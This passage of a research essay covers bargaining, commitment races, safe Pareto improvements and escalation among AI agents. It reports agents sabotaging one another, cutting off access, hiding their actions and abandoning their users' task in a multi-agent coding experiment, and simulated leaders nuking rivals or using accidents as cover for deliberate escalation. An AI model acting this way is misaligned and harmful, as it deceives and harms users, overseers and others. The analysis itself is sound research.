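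Welfare functions rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function must rate (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both parties. So no sensible impartial welfare function supports the second party's demand for (1, 11), even though that outcome is Pareto-optimal.

It is hard to choose among the remaining rules because each has a reasonable argument for it. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules compare one party's payoffs with the other's, which assumes that both are measured on the same scale. If B's maker tripled all its numbers, B would value the new format at 3 and the old one at 6. If only one format could be chosen, the utilitarian rule would now select the old format and the egalitarian rule the new one. Rescaling does not affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky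 rules, but none of the four rules has all five of the desirable properties that Stastny and colleagues list.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses another kind of rule, *envy-freeness*, which requires only that nobody would rather have someone else's share, so nobody has to compare two people's satisfaction. But it cites experiments in which people's judgments of fairness often depended more on whether everyone was equally satisfied. Strangers would find this hard to judge, because they usually have no reliable way of telling how satisfied the other side is.

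### Training agents on different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested how much such disagreements affect agents that learn by trial and error, using four simulated environments. Two of them, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. Each player has a color, scores 1 for picking up any coin, and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of that color.

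The other two environments, a repeated version of the format game and a new version of the Coin Game, were asymmetric bargaining problems. The new Coin Game has a Cooperation coin, which the players can collect only by moving onto it together, and a Disagreement coin, which only the player of the matching color can collect. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but one player benefits more from it. A rule that also gives weight to equality would let the other player sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

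The experiments used two learning methods. The first, a variant of *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, learns both a way for the two players to maximize a chosen welfare function and a way to punish. It starts by cooperating and switches to punishment when it detects that its partner is cheating. Some of these agents were trained on the utilitarian rule and others on an *inequity-averse* rule, which subtracts from the total reward a penalty for unequal rewards. The second method, *LOLA*, has no explicit welfare function. A LOLA agent considers how its behavior will affect what the other agent learns.

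The researchers did not want to favor either rule when they scored the results. They therefore scored each pair's joint policy $\pi$ under every welfare function $w$ in use and kept the best score:

$$\max_{w}\ \frac{w(\pi)-w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'}w(\pi')-w(\pi^d)}$$

A pair scores 1 if it reaches the best outcome under any of the rules, and 0 if it completely fails to cooperate ($\pi^d$).

In the two social dilemmas, agents generally cooperated with partners from other training runs about as well as with partners from their own. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when partners from separate runs had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents also had trouble, even though nobody had given them a welfare function. In the format game, agents from different training runs settled on different formats and failed when paired with each other.

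The table shows the tit-for-tat agents' scores in the new Coin Game. The rows give the rule one player accepted, and the columns give the rule the other accepted. "Either" refers to a more flexible kind of agent.

| | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

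The clash between the rules was severe in one seating (0.12) and harmless in the other (0.92), probably because only the worse-off player has a complaint about inequality. If that player is inequity-averse, it takes Disagreement coins that its utilitarian partner thinks it should leave alone. If the better-off player is inequity-averse, it has less to object to than its partner does.

Stastny and colleagues observed that tit-for-tat agents treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them. The utilitarian agent can easily make this mistake, because it has learned what a cooperative partner does, and a partner that gains by doing something else looks much like a greedy player. The punishment was also harsh, since the researchers had trained the punishing agent to reduce the other player's reward as far as possible.

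In the format game, the agents didn't mistake disagreement for cheating, because a partner gains nothing by saving in the wrong format. But they had no other response to disagreement either, and each kept using its own format.

The experiments show that the problem can occur, but give little evidence of how common it would be. Every agent knew its partner's exact rewards, information that real agents would seldom have. The researchers discarded some training runs, including those in which an agent trained on the utilitarian rule had learned the egalitarian outcome. In the new Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome, so sorting them by rule made little difference.

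### Agents that can switch rules

A *norm-adaptive* agent can follow different rules of fairness in different circumstances. Stastny and colleagues built one by giving the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether that behavior fits another welfare function in its set.
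3. If it does, the agent treats the behavior as a disagreement and picks again from its set.
4. If it doesn't, and the partner is gaining by it, the agent punishes.

Checking for disagreement first keeps the agent from punishing a partner that is only following another acceptable rule. In the format game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common. In the new Coin Game, making the inequity-averse player flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the utilitarian player flexible raised it to 0.91.

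Finding a common rule takes time, so this remedy suits repeated encounters better than a single meeting at a narrow gap. If two agents accept the same two rules and each picks one at random each time, they fail once on average before they match. With ten rules, they fail nine times on average. An agent can help them match sooner by trying the rules its partner is most likely to use.

Flexible agents are also easy to exploit. Suppose both makers of the agents in the format game build agents that accept either format and pick at random until they match. Apart from the early failures, the agents average 3 and 1.5. If B's maker builds an agent that accepts only the old format, A always ends up giving way, and B gets 2. The makers' choices produce the following payoffs:

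| | B is flexible | B insists on the old format |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A insists on the new format** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer wants its agent to insist on its own idea of fairness if the other agent is flexible, and to be flexible if the other agent insists. The developers therefore face a bargaining problem of their own over whose agent should be more accommodating.

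Stastny and colleagues argue that better design can't remove this trade-off. If B plays its part in the equilibrium where both use the old format, A can get at most 2, because in an equilibrium A is already doing as well as it can against B's strategy. Similarly, B can get at most 1 if A plays its part in the new-format equilibrium. A's maker could build an agent that lets an insistent B get more than 1. But B would then gain by insisting, so the new format would no longer be an equilibrium.

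### Fairness in language models

Developers do not usually train language models to maximize a particular welfare function, but the models may behave as though they were maximizing one. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a repeated game in which the researchers varied how differently two agents valued the outcome. When the difference was small, the agents acted as though they were equal, and one of them passed up moves that would have benefited it more in the short run. When the difference was large, both acted more or less selfishly. Their behavior changed suddenly as the difference grew. If two companies' models switched at different points, one might still share equally while the other acted selfishly.

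A model told which rule to follow may not follow it consistently. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave an agent documents about one of six ethical frameworks and had it negotiate the allocation of hospital resources among eight patients. Its partner either had no framework or had a bias toward certain demographic groups. The agents given documents did not consistently choose what their framework would recommend. The models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were fairly old, and the agents were dividing resources among other people. Still, two companies that agreed on a welfare function would need to check that their agents used it.

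Experience can help models agree without exchanging messages. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) tested a repeated game in which players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Without communication, GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With communication, they improved only slightly and coordinated less well overall.

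Models from different developers do not always bargain worse than copies of the same model. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), where agents could exchange messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 Mini reached 79.8% on a measure of joint efficiency when their goals conflicted strongly, while pairs of copies reached 63.7% and 68.2%. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank as their goals became more compatible. This is some evidence that models from different developers do not necessarily have incompatible ideas of fairness, although these agents could use messages to discover disagreements and silent agents cannot.

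### Commitment races

A maker gains by insisting when the other side is flexible, so it may want to commit its agent to a hard demand before the other maker does. Suppose Waymo announced that its taxis would never reverse on a narrow street. If Zoox believed this, it would do best to have its own taxis give way, because it would then get a payoff of 3 instead of 0. But if Zoox had already made the same announcement, the two companies' taxis would jam every time they met on a narrow street.

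Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap on a much larger scale. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the choice in front of them came about. It runs roughly like this:

1. Such an agent will make a threat or a hard demand if it expects the other side to give in and not retaliate.
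2. It will also give in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, unless it cares enough about its reputation.
3. An agent that commits itself before learning of the other's commitments can therefore get much more than one that commits afterward.
4. So each agent has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in an outcome that is terrible for both.

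"Early" here refers to what an agent knows, not to clock time. An agent that works out what its rival has committed to, even by reasoning alone, already has to respond to that commitment.

Well-intentioned commitments can still prevent agreement. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each committed to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These solutions coincide in the format game. If the agents could also use a third format that gives A 1 point and B 2.5, the Nash solution would still be (3, 1.5), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would move to about (2.67, 1.67) because B's highest possible payoff would be larger. If A has committed to accept no less than 3 and B no less than 1.67, no agreement satisfies both. They get nothing, even though the two solutions differ by only a third of a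 point for A and a sixth of a point for B.

An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they might still commit too soon, since waiting to learn more gives the other side a chance to commit first. Another objection is that people seldom carry out threats or fight damaging battles. But an AI system might bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and it might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo claims only that the stakes justify more work on the problem, not that disaster is the default outcome.

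The second step looks like the weakest. If agents don't give in to hard demands, nobody gains by making them. An agent can refuse unfair demands just often enough that the other agent gains nothing by making them. If it refused them every time, two agents with different ideas of fairness would never agree, like the two enemies of bullying. In the example with three formats, suppose A proposes its Nash share of 3 and B thinks A's fair share is 2.67. If B accepts with a probability slightly below 8/9, A averages slightly less than 2.67, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B thinks is fair. The agents then fail to agree about one time in nine instead of every time, and a greedier demand would fail more often.

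This seems a real improvement for agents whose ideas of fairness are close. But it works only if B sees the demand before answering, and it can't help with a partner that committed earlier in the hope of meeting agents that always give in. Nor does it tell an agent what is fair in a complicated situation. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first argued that superintelligent systems could avoid the race by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, and fell back on the claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

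Letting agents withdraw their demands may not work either. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if the demands proved incompatible. But an agent known to back down invites the other to demand more, so both might prefer to make demands they can't withdraw. The Center, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, considers a different kind of commitment more promising.

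### Making failure less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that leaves every party at least as well off as in the original game, however the agents would have played it. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it.

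By default, both representatives raise an army, because an unarmed country is open to invasion and does worse whatever the other does. If both then demand the desert, they go to war, which costs each country 3. The improvement works in four steps:

1. The governments tell their representatives not to raise an army.
2. They also tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, with a payoff of −3 each.
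3. The representatives now face the same choices and payoffs as before under different names, so they should choose as they would have done.
4. If they would have gone to war, they now make two unarmed demands, which actually leave each country with a payoff of 1.

| Who demands the desert | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
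| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument assumes only that the representatives ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If they would otherwise have played the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, and war would have broken out one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. They help as long as the chance of war without them isn't zero.

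The governments need to verify a lot before they can rely on this. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and binding, and that each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives matching ones. If Bobbesia disarmed and Aliceland secretly did not, Aliceland would get 5 and Bobbesia −5. Each government must also know that the other's representative dreads an unarmed clash as much as a war. A representative that knew the clash was harmless would have much less reason to back down.

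Two AI developers would have to arrange all this before their agents met, so the encounter would no longer be strictly without communication. But the developers would have less to negotiate than if they tried to agree on a welfare function, and neither would have to lower its demands.

Because a representative's motives are hard to see, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for commitments that others can check afterward by watching what happens. In one scheme, the parties promise what they will really do after each possible combination of moves in a *token game*. They then play the game, choosing moves that have no effect of their own, for example by writing them on slips of paper and turning them over together. An observer who sees the slips and what the parties do next can tell whether they kept the promise, without knowing how they made their choices.

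Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the parties promise payments to each other. In experiments with randomly generated two-player games, this made improvements available much more often. Their method can be applied to the original format game, if payoffs can be transferred like money:

| Formats the agents choose as tokens | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the token game |
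|---|---|---|
| Both new | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both old | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Different | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

If both agents choose "old," for instance, they actually use the new format and A pays B 1, which leaves A with 3 and B with 2. A's new payoff is always halfway between its old payoff and 4, and B's payoffs don't change, so neither agent has a reason to choose differently.

This example also shows that a safe Pareto improvement may offer little. If the agents play the mixed equilibrium, their choices still differ 5/9 of the time. A's average payoff doubles to 2.67, while B's stays at 0.67. By the conditions that Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove, no scheme of this type can help B in this game. Since B neither gains nor loses by taking part, its maker might hold out for a different arrangement. In games with several possible improvements, the parties may disagree about which one to adopt, which creates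 another bargaining problem.

Programs that can read each other's code can also use what *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls *renegotiation*. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one version leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs. In the format game, that would guarantee A a payoff of at least 2 and B a payoff of at least 1.

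Safer conflict might encourage higher demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. The representatives in the desert have no reason to demand more, because they still treat a clash as a war. But a government that knows the clash is harmless might appoint a tougher representative. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the other side to foresee this and to refuse any improvement that encourages higher demands. How an agent could show that it has not raised its demands because of the improvement is still an open question.

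### Surrogate goals in language models

Some safe Pareto improvements need a change by only one side. One example is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that a principal gives its agent to draw threats away from things the principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. The surrogate threat is that the company will burn the same amount of money instead. If the owner's agent gives in to both threats equally often, the company loses nothing by making the surrogate threat, and if the agent refuses, the restaurant isn't harmed.

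It is hard to make a model react to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a real one. The researchers tried explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt, training the model further, and splitting the task among separate prompts. In the split version, the model first checks whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. The prompt used to decide whether to give in therefore contains no indication that the threat was harmless.

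Further training matched the responses most closely, the separate prompts were close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The separate prompts had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, they changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for further training. The models came from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so newer ones might follow the simple prompt better. But the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in April 2026 that current models were still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

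Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether an agent could have a surrogate goal, but not whether a rival would believe that it did. A company that doubts the agent cares about burned money will go back to threatening the restaurant. To convince the company, the agent's principal would have to let it inspect or test the agent, and the company could then also see any hard demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that transparency lets agents verify cooperative commitments but can also make aggressive ones more credible, and so more tempting.

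## Escalation between agents that cannot explain themselves

Two agents can end up in a damaging contest even if neither has made a threat or a hard demand. In *escalation*, each side answers the other's last move with a stronger one. Sometimes this happens because each agent follows a fixed rule that triggers the other's, without either forming any opinion of the other. In other cases, an agent mistakes interference for an attack and strikes back, which gives the other agent a real attack to respond to.

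### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than \$1.7 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at \$35.54. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's \$23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out why by watching the prices from day to day. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. After $n$ rounds, a price of $p$ had therefore become

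$$p\times(0.9983\times 1.270589)^n\approx p\times 1.2684^n$$

Each round raised both prices by about 27%. At one round a day, a price of \$100 would have reached roughly \$23.4 million in 52 days. The actual peak, on April 18, was \$23,698,655.93. Eisen had earlier seen bordeebook asking \$3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds would raise that to within \$50 of the peak.

Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath apparently had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have it and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath. If so, bordeebook was a possible customer of profnath's, and neither seller was hostile to the other.

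Prices keep rising whenever the two factors multiply to more than 1, and neither seller could tell whether they did from its own factor. If profnath had tested its program against a copy, the price would have fallen by about 0.3% a round. Two copies of bordeebook's program would have raised it by 61% a round. A message between the programs would have changed nothing, because neither had any way to use one. But either seller could have stopped the increases by setting a maximum price. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), they stopped when profnath noticed. Profnath cut its price to \$106.23, and bordeebook's program promptly set its own at \$134.97, which is 1.270589 times as much.

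The booksellers had weeks to notice because each round between their programs took a day, whereas trading programs complete a round in a fraction of a second. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about \$1 trillion in 15 minutes and recovered most of it the same day. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva cite escalating interactions between high-frequency trading programs as one of the causes.

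The same arithmetic applies to force. Suppose one country's border system answers each incursion with an equal number of drones, and its neighbor's system answers with 10% more. The number of drones sent doubles in a little over seven rounds. If each round takes a minute, it grows a hundredfold in about 48 minutes, unless one side runs out first.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic told three copies of Claude to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. Each agent repeatedly found its work gone and something else in its place, and the agents formed a view of one another.

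Every model Anthropic tested quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to shut down one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguise what they were doing. None had started out hostile, since each was only following its instructions, but their belief that the obstruction was deliberate became true once they began to retaliate.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them by how they ended:

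- In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out.
- In a settlement by passivity, all the agents but one gave up.
- In a truce, all three agreed on a way to stop.
- The remaining episodes were still unsettled after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

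In some of Mythos 5's episodes, one agent first won by force and then gave the others their access back, so the 98% does not measure how peaceful the model was. In Anthropic's reading, models that are better at carrying out tasks can also resort to force sooner, so greater ability alone does not make an agent better at getting along with others.

The agents had no chat window, and many of the truces came about through files. An agent would leave a note on the shared machine, or in the message attached to a code change, apologizing for the sabotage, explaining that the agents had conflicting instructions and asking for a human to step in. Because such a note is a message, we can learn little from these truces about agents that have nowhere to leave one, such as two drones over a border.

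In several Mythos 5 episodes the agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the program would win. This created a new bargaining problem, because the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that the others would accept as neutral but on which Rust was likely to win. It won, and the other two gave up the task their users had set them. This was good for the shared machine, but those users might not have agreed to it.

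Using copies of one model probably affected both the fighting and the peacemaking. If one copy tends to suspect sabotage, so do the other two. But copies are also likely to look for notes in the same places and to find the same proposal reasonable, whereas a mixed group might include an agent that reads an apology as a trick. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, four with agents from a single company's model and one with a mixture. Agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running on the same model in a single-model town. The agents could talk freely, so this evidence is indirect, but it is a reason not to expect the 98% figure to hold between rival companies' agents.

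Language-model agents do not always sabotage each other when they can. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents compete for jobs, an agent could spend a small amount of energy to make a job worthless to anyone who tried it. Only one agent did so, four times across all the runs. Sabotage may have been rare because the agents had little provocation. They knew about one another and did not see their finished work vanish.

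### What one act of interference should prove

Whether an agent should take interference for an attack depends on how common it thinks attackers are. Suppose that 90% of hostile strangers would overwrite its work. So would 30% of harmless ones, because they happen to have conflicting instructions. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{overwritten})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{overwritten})}=\frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{0.9}{0.3}$$

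The overwriting triples an agent's odds that the stranger is hostile, whatever those odds were before. The table shows the result for a suspicious agent and a trusting one.

| Estimate before | After one overwrite | After five, each counted as new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 6% | 83% |

If failing to resist an attacker is as bad as starting a needless fight, an agent should strike back only if it thinks the stranger is more likely hostile than not. After seeing the same single overwrite, the suspicious agent should fight and the trusting one should wait, and both will have reasoned correctly.

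The last column mistakenly treats each overwrite as separate evidence, which is an easy error to make. A harmless agent with conflicting instructions will restore its own version as persistently as an attacker would. After the first overwrite, the next four are therefore equally likely in both cases, and the trusting agent's estimate should still be 6%. In Anthropic's experiment every agent kept redoing its work, so an agent that made this mistake would have become steadily surer that it was under attack.

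Retaliation is stronger evidence of hostility, because few harmless agents would seem to have a reason for it. Suppose the suspicious agent now locks the trusting one out, and that 50% of hostile strangers would do this but only 2% of harmless ones. The trusting agent's estimate that the other is hostile rises from 6% to 60%, so it fights back too, even though only one of the two agents was suspicious at first.

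But a harmless agent that believes it is under attack may also lock others out. If the trusting agent puts the chance of a harmless stranger doing this at 20%, its estimate that the stranger is hostile rises only to 13%, and it keeps waiting. To allow for this possibility, it must consider how its own work looked to the other agent. Anthropic suspects that this explains why the models behaved differently. It thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. A similar failure led the tit-for-tat agents of Stastny and colleagues to punish partners for following a different rule of fairness.

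The amount of damage can also mislead. An accident can kill as many people as an attack, so the number of deaths may be weak evidence of intent, but people tend to give it more weight than it deserves. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a set of earlier foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o in place of human participants. In one, participants judged whether a military incident was deliberate, and the number of deaths varied. GPT-4o's judgments shifted in the same direction as people's. In the original experiments, discussing the case in a group had not significantly reduced people's bias. Newer models may differ from GPT-4o, but they too learn from human writing about conflict.

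### The cost of trusting nobody

An agent's starting estimate should depend on the kind of environment it is in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organization may control all the agents, or several organizations may agree on rules for a shared environment. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

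An organization that controls every agent can look up which one changed a file and what instructions it had. In an open environment, nobody may be able to do this, so an unfamiliar agent that interferes by accident can leave the same traces as an attacker. Attackers are also likely to be more common there than inside a company. An agent that learned to trust others inside its developer's company could therefore be too trusting on the internet, and one trained to resist attackers on the internet could start conflicts with other agents inside a company.

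A common response in computer security is *zero trust*, where a system treats no user or program as safe by default and checks every request. For an agent that cannot check the strangers it meets, this means refusing to deal with them. Reid and colleagues list locking down what an agent may do as one of two settings for open environments. This protects the agent without having to work out who is hostile.

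The cost is the business it turns away. Suppose that dealing with a harmless stranger is worth 3 and dealing with a hostile one costs 50. If 2% of strangers are hostile, an agent that deals with everyone averages

$$0.98\times 3-0.02\times 50=1.94$$

per encounter, and one that refuses everyone gets 0. Refusing becomes the better policy only when more than about 5.7% of strangers are hostile. The figure is much lower if one bad encounter could be catastrophic: with a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, it falls to 0.06%. Zero trust therefore suits a power station better than a travel-booking agent.

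Whether a restriction provokes other agents also depends on who imposes it. On the shared machine, an agent that cut off the others' access could have described this as ordinary caution, but Anthropic counted it as settling the matter by force, and the agents that lost access had good reason to see it as an attack. The same restriction would have provoked none of them if the machine's owner had given each agent its own files from the start.

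### Simulated crises between states

Escalation matters most where the agents control weapons, but the public evidence about such agents comes from simulations. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

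*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) directly tested how much communication matters. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The payoffs have the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma on the shared server, with attacking in place of running at full speed. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played 20 games in each version.

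| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages | 65% |
| Two agents, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |

With or without messages, wars between agents that did not know when the game would end almost always began in the first round, before either agent had done anything to the other. Misread interference therefore cannot explain most of these wars. Many agents explained the attack as a precaution. An agent could read its opponent's first message only after the first round, so the messages themselves cannot explain much of the drop from 65% to 42.5%. The agents seem to have gone to war less often simply because they knew they would be able to talk. Each game used a single model, so the experiment does not show how agents from different developers would treat each other.

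In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a territorial crisis. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Each leader also announced its intended action, but the announcement was not binding, and the other side saw it only afterward.

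At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, including every game between models from different companies. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The table compares that game with two others from the same scenario, which tests a country's commitment to its allies. On Payne's scale, nuclear threats and displays start at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450, and threats of an all-out strike at 850. Full nuclear war is 1,000.

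| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |

If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.2 only against a copy in this scenario, it would have seen a long and fairly calm standoff. But these are single games, and games between copies are not always calm. When Claude played itself in another scenario, the two sides reached nuclear weapons on the fourth turn.

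Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a leader chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The leader learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. Full nuclear war broke out three times, and in two of them an accident had pushed GPT-5.2's choice to the top of the scale.

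The leaders could have used their public statements to explain an accident, but some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. In one game Claude reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accident for part of a plan, which would provide cover for a deliberate escalation. An opponent might not have believed a truthful explanation anyway, since a leader that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing.

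Restraint was just as easy to misread. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents came to treat escalation as safe. But it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Twice, just before GPT-5.2 struck, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down.

### From simulations to real forces

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions also gave each leader a hostile first impression of the other. They described one leader's opponent as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and the other's as an imperialist power. In the Bayesian example, this corresponds to a prior closer to 50% than to 2% for both sides.

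League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers and got a very different result from Payne's. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. Giving that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, led to nuclear use. League and Dawson suggest that objectives may matter more than any tendency in the models. But they ran only a few games of each kind, and their players described moves in their own words instead of picking from a list. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference from Payne's game was responsible.

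Small changes in wording can matter as much. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power that could destroy a defenseless rival. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93%. GPT-5.2, which was restrained in Payne's games without a deadline, recommended a launch at least 93% of the time in every version and every language. So neither experiment shows a fixed disposition that a rival state could plan around.

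These simulations are good evidence that language models can escalate against one another, and that the opponent and the instructions make a large difference, but poor evidence of how often real forces would escalate. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no open-ended wargame run with language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a model may both play a side and decide the results of its moves, so an escalation can come from its role as referee. Matlin would use such games to look for failures in AI advisers, which seems to give them about the right weight.

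People also stand between real models and nuclear weapons. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says Cold War incidents were contained partly because the superpowers had direct channels to each other, and partly because leaders had hours to decide. States have also agreed on how their forces should behave when they meet.

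Those protections are weakest for systems that act in seconds, far below the level of a head of state. Boulanin and colleagues describe how two states' cyber agents could escalate against each other. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through, and the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than passive defense. Neither needs to misjudge the other's intentions, and both may be doing what their principals asked. Two armies' ground vehicles, which Rosenschein and Genesereth had in mind in the 1980s, could get into a similar loop. Few such systems would deliberate over a list of 30 options, as Payne's simulated leaders did. Many would probably follow simpler rules, and the two booksellers may be a better guide to how those systems would behave.

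## Rules fixed before the agents meet

If agents can't negotiate when they meet, their developers can negotiate rules for them beforehand, or a public authority can set rules for everyone. A maximum price set in advance would have stopped the two booksellers' programs, and a rule assigning separate files would have kept three copies of Claude from fighting over one program.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined a standards committee in which designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony choose the rules by which their companies' digital assistants will deal with one another. Each designer still programs an assistant to serve their own company's customers, so the committee needs rules under which selfish designers will choose to build well-behaved agents.

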